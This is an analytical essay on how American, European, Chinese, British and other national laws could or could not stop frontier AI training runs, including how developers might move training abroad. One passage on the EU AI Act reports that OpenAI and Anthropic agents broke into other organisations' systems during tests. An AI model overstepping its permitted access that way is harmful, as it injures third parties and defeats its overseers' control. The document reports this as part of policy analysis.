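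Export controls are better suited to a company that moves its training run abroad. The Commerce Department can refuse a licence for the chips, and the 2018 act lets it restrict some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The United States could therefore carry out much of a treaty's policy towards non-party states under existing law, but it lacks a comparable power over domestic laboratories.

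Other federal powers have similar limits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President block certain transactions in a declared emergency, but only where a foreign country or national has an interest in them. The Defense Production Act can give government orders priority and supported Biden's reporting rule, but Congress wrote it to promote production. A President who sent officials to close a data centre without authority from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. The government can also use its position as a customer, as when the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, but losing government business does not make training illegal.

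### The dispute over licensing

A federal licence to train would close the gap that export controls leave. Opponents' first objection is the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers all state AI law, including rules for ordinary businesses that use AI, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of licensing a few very large training runs.

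Matt Schruers, the association's president, makes the better point that small firms find it harder than large ones to follow conflicting state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A high threshold answers most of this concern, because a start-up that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford legal advice. The draft treaties, however, would require approval starting at 10^22 operations, a scale at which universities and small companies work. The expense and delay would be much harder to justify for them.

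Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" entrench the incumbents by letting them design the system and shut others out, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. He was responding to an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Le Pogam also said that Amodei had not explained how to control the officials who would have the power to stop development.

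The worry that licensing would protect established firms is reasonable, because it has done so in other industries. But even without a licence, six large companies already meet to set the standards themselves under the White House accord. Officials also already act with few checks. Commerce was able to suspend two models with an unpublished letter that gave Anthropic no details of the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at the time about "the government picking the customers". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process based on technical facts. Published criteria and a right of appeal would give courts a basis for reviewing a regulator's decisions, though they would not ensure that the regulator decides well.

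Some critics accept a narrower law. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports worldwide rules to keep people in practical control of AI development. He fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to bans on ordinary uses of AI in research, including medicine, and that these bans will harm economic growth and national security. A licensing authority could approve such uses, but each exception would give developers another way to argue that restricted work should be allowed.

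Competition with China is the hardest objection to a purely American licence. Amodei has delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, which he calls "very substantial" given that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead, although other work could continue in the meantime. Anthropic's restraint has not stopped its American rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

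A federal rule would solve the problem between Anthropic and Google, but it could not bind a Chinese company. Wiblin suggests tightening chip controls first, which he thinks would strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations. Tighter controls might preserve the American lead while Washington slowed its own companies, or they might persuade Beijing that the real purpose was to hold China back. Congress could also pass the licensing law now but delay its strictest limits until China accepted equivalent ones. American negotiators could then offer limits that American courts were ready to enforce.

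## European, Chinese and other national laws on AI development

A treaty could not rely on American law alone, because developers also work in China and sell their models around the world. The European Union and China both regulate AI companies in more detail than the United States does. But most of their rules apply once a company offers a model to others or uses it, so they are better at keeping a finished model off the market than at preventing its training.

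### What triggers the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes models, which are the trained networks themselves, from systems, which add the software and interfaces people need to use them. The act's duties on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American developer that trains a model in Texas has these duties if it sells access in Germany, but generally not if it never offers the model in Europe.

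The EU's AI Act requires every provider to document its model, share information with regulators and with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is just as capable.

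The threshold is ten times the upper limit in the 2025 draft treaties, so a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, which those drafts would forbid, would not reach it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Developers plan their computing well before a large run, so the Commission may learn of a run while it is still under way, but the provider does not need permission to continue.

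A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and it comes closer than the act to restraining development. Signatories promise to "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, which contains this promise, and Meta did not sign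 the code. As under California's SB 53, each company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, and if they are insufficient it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

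None of these powers is an order to stop training. A company willing to give up its European customers could continue, although the prospect of losing them might change how it develops a model. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far this influence extends. On one view, a company can train a single model for the whole world and prepare extra paperwork for Europe. On the other, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so customers everywhere get the European version. The second view is more convincing for changes to training than for filters that a company can switch on country by country.

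The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

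A harder case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone based in the EU. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, suggests that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests so far and is assessing the answers. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents.

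Enforcement may also cause political conflict. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Recalling an American company's best model would provoke a much larger dispute.

### Research, armies and models that stay inside the company

The dispute over the hacking incidents arises from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that an agent attacking a real company's network is being tested in those conditions. The developers could answer that real-world testing means a deliberate trial and that they had planned a simulated test. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might instead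 treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The act also excludes systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a company operates them. A contractor could build a system to plan cyberattacks for a European army without meeting any of the act's duties, but the act would apply if the contractor later sold the system to a bank. European governments would therefore need separate legislation to carry out a treaty that covered military models.

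Internal deployment is the hardest question for a capability treaty. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and a company might never release a later model but use it to design the next one. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers models and systems that a company uses only internally.

Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act probably covers much internal use of AI. Article 2 applies to providers that put a system into service in the EU, which by definition includes supplying it "for own use". A company that gives an internal coding agent to staff in its Paris office has arguably put that agent into service. The argument is harder to make for models, because the corresponding rule mentions only placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, in the act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider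 builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most models in serious internal use would qualify, because engineers can do little with a model that has no tools or interface.

The same recital also exempts a company from the duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research agent fits this description, but the Commission could reply that an agent that writes much of the code for the company's next product is essential to that product.

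Another possible defence is Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year more leniently than work to develop or scale up a product. On this reading, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study deception would count as scientific research, while using an agent to speed up work on a company's next commercial model would count as product development. The analogy is sensible, but a court need not accept it.

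Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the act might then cover weaker internal systems but miss the most capable ones. The AI Office appears to be watching the issue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office briefed the act's advisory forum on developments including the automation of AI research.

Even if the Commission adopted Pistillo's whole argument, two large gaps would remain. He accepts that the act arguably does not cover research and development before internal deployment, which would include the training run. The act also would not apply to a company whose staff used the model only in California and sent none of its output to Europe, because the company would have no connection with the EU.

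### Chinese rules and unwritten instructions

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They have been in force since August 2023. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model of any size for its own use, or for customers abroad, without coming under the measures.

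A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the provider of a public chatbot must also register the service, and officials test it before it can launch, so the procedure works much like licensing even though it is called "filing". By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

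The tests are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard requires providers to check samples of their training data for unlawful material. They must also compile at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those the testers select. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Registration puts some pressure on developers that offer no public service themselves, because a company building a chatbot on another firm's model has to choose a registered one.

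Another set of rules does cover research before release. Since December 2023, Chinese organisations working in ethically sensitive fields, including companies, have had to set up ethics review committees. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including algorithms that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that endanger safety or health. A committee can refuse approval, so on paper this is closer to a power to stop development than anything in the AI Act. But the developer's own committee makes the first decision, and the list of projects needing outside review contains no compute threshold.

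The Chinese state also controls companies in ways not described in its published rules. Officials can summon executives or delay permits, and many companies have internal Communist Party committees. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public. A government that can do this could probably stop a training run without a new law.

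China could therefore carry out a treaty quickly, but other parties would find it hard to verify this. An unpublished instruction can lapse without any outsider noticing. The judges in the 2011 seabed opinion rejected private agreements between a sponsoring state and its miner partly for this reason. Officials could also informally ask a company to train a model that China had promised not to build. Under the law of attribution, the training would be China's own act, but a claimant would have to prove what officials said in private.

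### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined what such jurisdictions have done about general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France and Germany. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk; testing models; prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

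The researchers included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or responded to a risk specific to such models. Any provision on loss of human control, or on help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, qualified. They left out defence and national security law, court decisions and most voluntary promises by companies. If a complete search of one area found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

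Of the 382 relevant provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 are binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea eight. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria, France and Germany, although EU law binds companies directly in the last two.

Bans on particular uses make up roughly half of the binding provisions in the study. Brazil's binding rules, for example, come from criminal law, the courts' administration and electoral law, and one of them applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Bans on capabilities are rarer, and only about a fifth of the 24 in the study are binding. No prohibition in the study takes effect at a defined level of capability.

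Only the EU and South Korea legally require developers to evaluate their own models. South Korea's law applies only to state-of-the-art models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet a severity test. It requires developers to assess and manage risks, but does not forbid training runs.

South Africa is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions where the researchers found no qualifying provision, binding or voluntary. Its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. A company could train a model there without being subject to any rule written for such models, though ordinary criminal, data and business law would still apply. Chile and Nigeria are in a similar position because each has only a bill that its legislature has not passed.

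The study records what the texts require, which may differ from how people behave. A Japanese interviewee told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study's four areas also come partly from the AI Act, which helps make the EU look thorough. Neither limitation matters much for a treaty. Many of the advisory texts address developers, but asking a company to assess or test its model does not limit what it may train.

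### Britain's institute and its criminal law

Britain has plenty of expertise in frontier models but almost no legal power over their developers. Schwab and colleagues found all twelve of Britain's binding provisions in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. The government's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and cannot make a company change a model or stop training one.

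In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the UK government said it would seek to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. Two years later, the researchers found no such law.

Britain's 2026 act shows how a state can outlaw an AI capability during development. Ministers announced that the legislation would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. A developer could be prosecuted even if it had never released the tool. By contrast, the EU AI Act's prohibitions apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The British approach works because the tool's purpose is obvious and no respectable company wants to build one. It would be much harder to apply to a general model whose developer did not intend its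 dangerous abilities.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate what its staff do there. A British law on training could therefore matter more than the study suggests. The study treats Britain as having no frontier developer, presumably because Google is American.

### What a developer can take abroad

If one country banned large training runs, a developer could easily find another without such a ban. Whether it could train there would depend on what it had to bring.

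A company can change its legal seat fairly easily, but the country it leaves may still apply its laws to the company. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Manus had built its agents on other companies' models, so it did not have to move the data centres that a frontier developer needs.

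Staff can move too, though not all will want to. In 2024 Microsoft asked several hundred employees in China, many of whom worked on cloud computing and AI, to consider transferring to other countries. A frontier developer might need only a few hundred people to continue its most important work, but rivals would try to hire anyone who preferred to stay.

A model's weights are easier to move than the engineers who built it, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Export law can forbid taking the drive abroad, but customs officers are unlikely to find it.

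A company that found a foreign data centre willing to rent to it could move only its training run abroad and keep its offices, staff and legal seat at home. The run of 5 × 10^24 operations would take less than a week on a large rented cluster. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre. The American rule of 16 November 2026 on overseas data centres targets this practice.

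Building a new data centre abroad is much slower. Even the fastest frontier site took about four months to build, and most places cannot supply the electricity such a site needs at short notice. The chips come through a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, but it depends on American permission to export the chips. South Africa's lack of AI rules would do little for a developer that could not get chips there.

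Companies also want to keep their customers, which may explain why they have mostly not carried out their threats to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the code of practice. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, but OpenAI did not leave when he signed SB 53 a year later. When California's attorney general agreed to the company's restructuring in October 2025, he said he had secured a commitment that it would stay in the state.

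These episodes suggest that governments should not be too frightened by threats that companies make while a bill is pending. But the laws that companies have accepted mainly require them to disclose information and manage risks. They might respond quite differently to a ban on training, which would threaten their main business. Companies can also keep developing a model that they withhold from a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there, and it continued to develop the model.

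The developer in the test case could rent a foreign data centre for a week far more cheaply than it could emigrate. Some countries might attract this business through lax checks, much as the seabed judges feared that sponsoring states "of convenience" would. The AI Act and China's rules on public services would not apply to the run if the developer kept the model out of both markets, and the run would probably end before any regulator received a reply to its first inquiry. The developer's home state could still prosecute its managers if the national ban covered their conduct abroad. It would be better to prevent the run by requiring the owners of large clusters to identify their customers and refuse forbidden work. If an American cloud company owns the foreign data centre, Congress could impose that duty on it directly. Otherwise the host country would have to impose it, so countries with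 many chips matter more to a treaty than countries with few AI laws.
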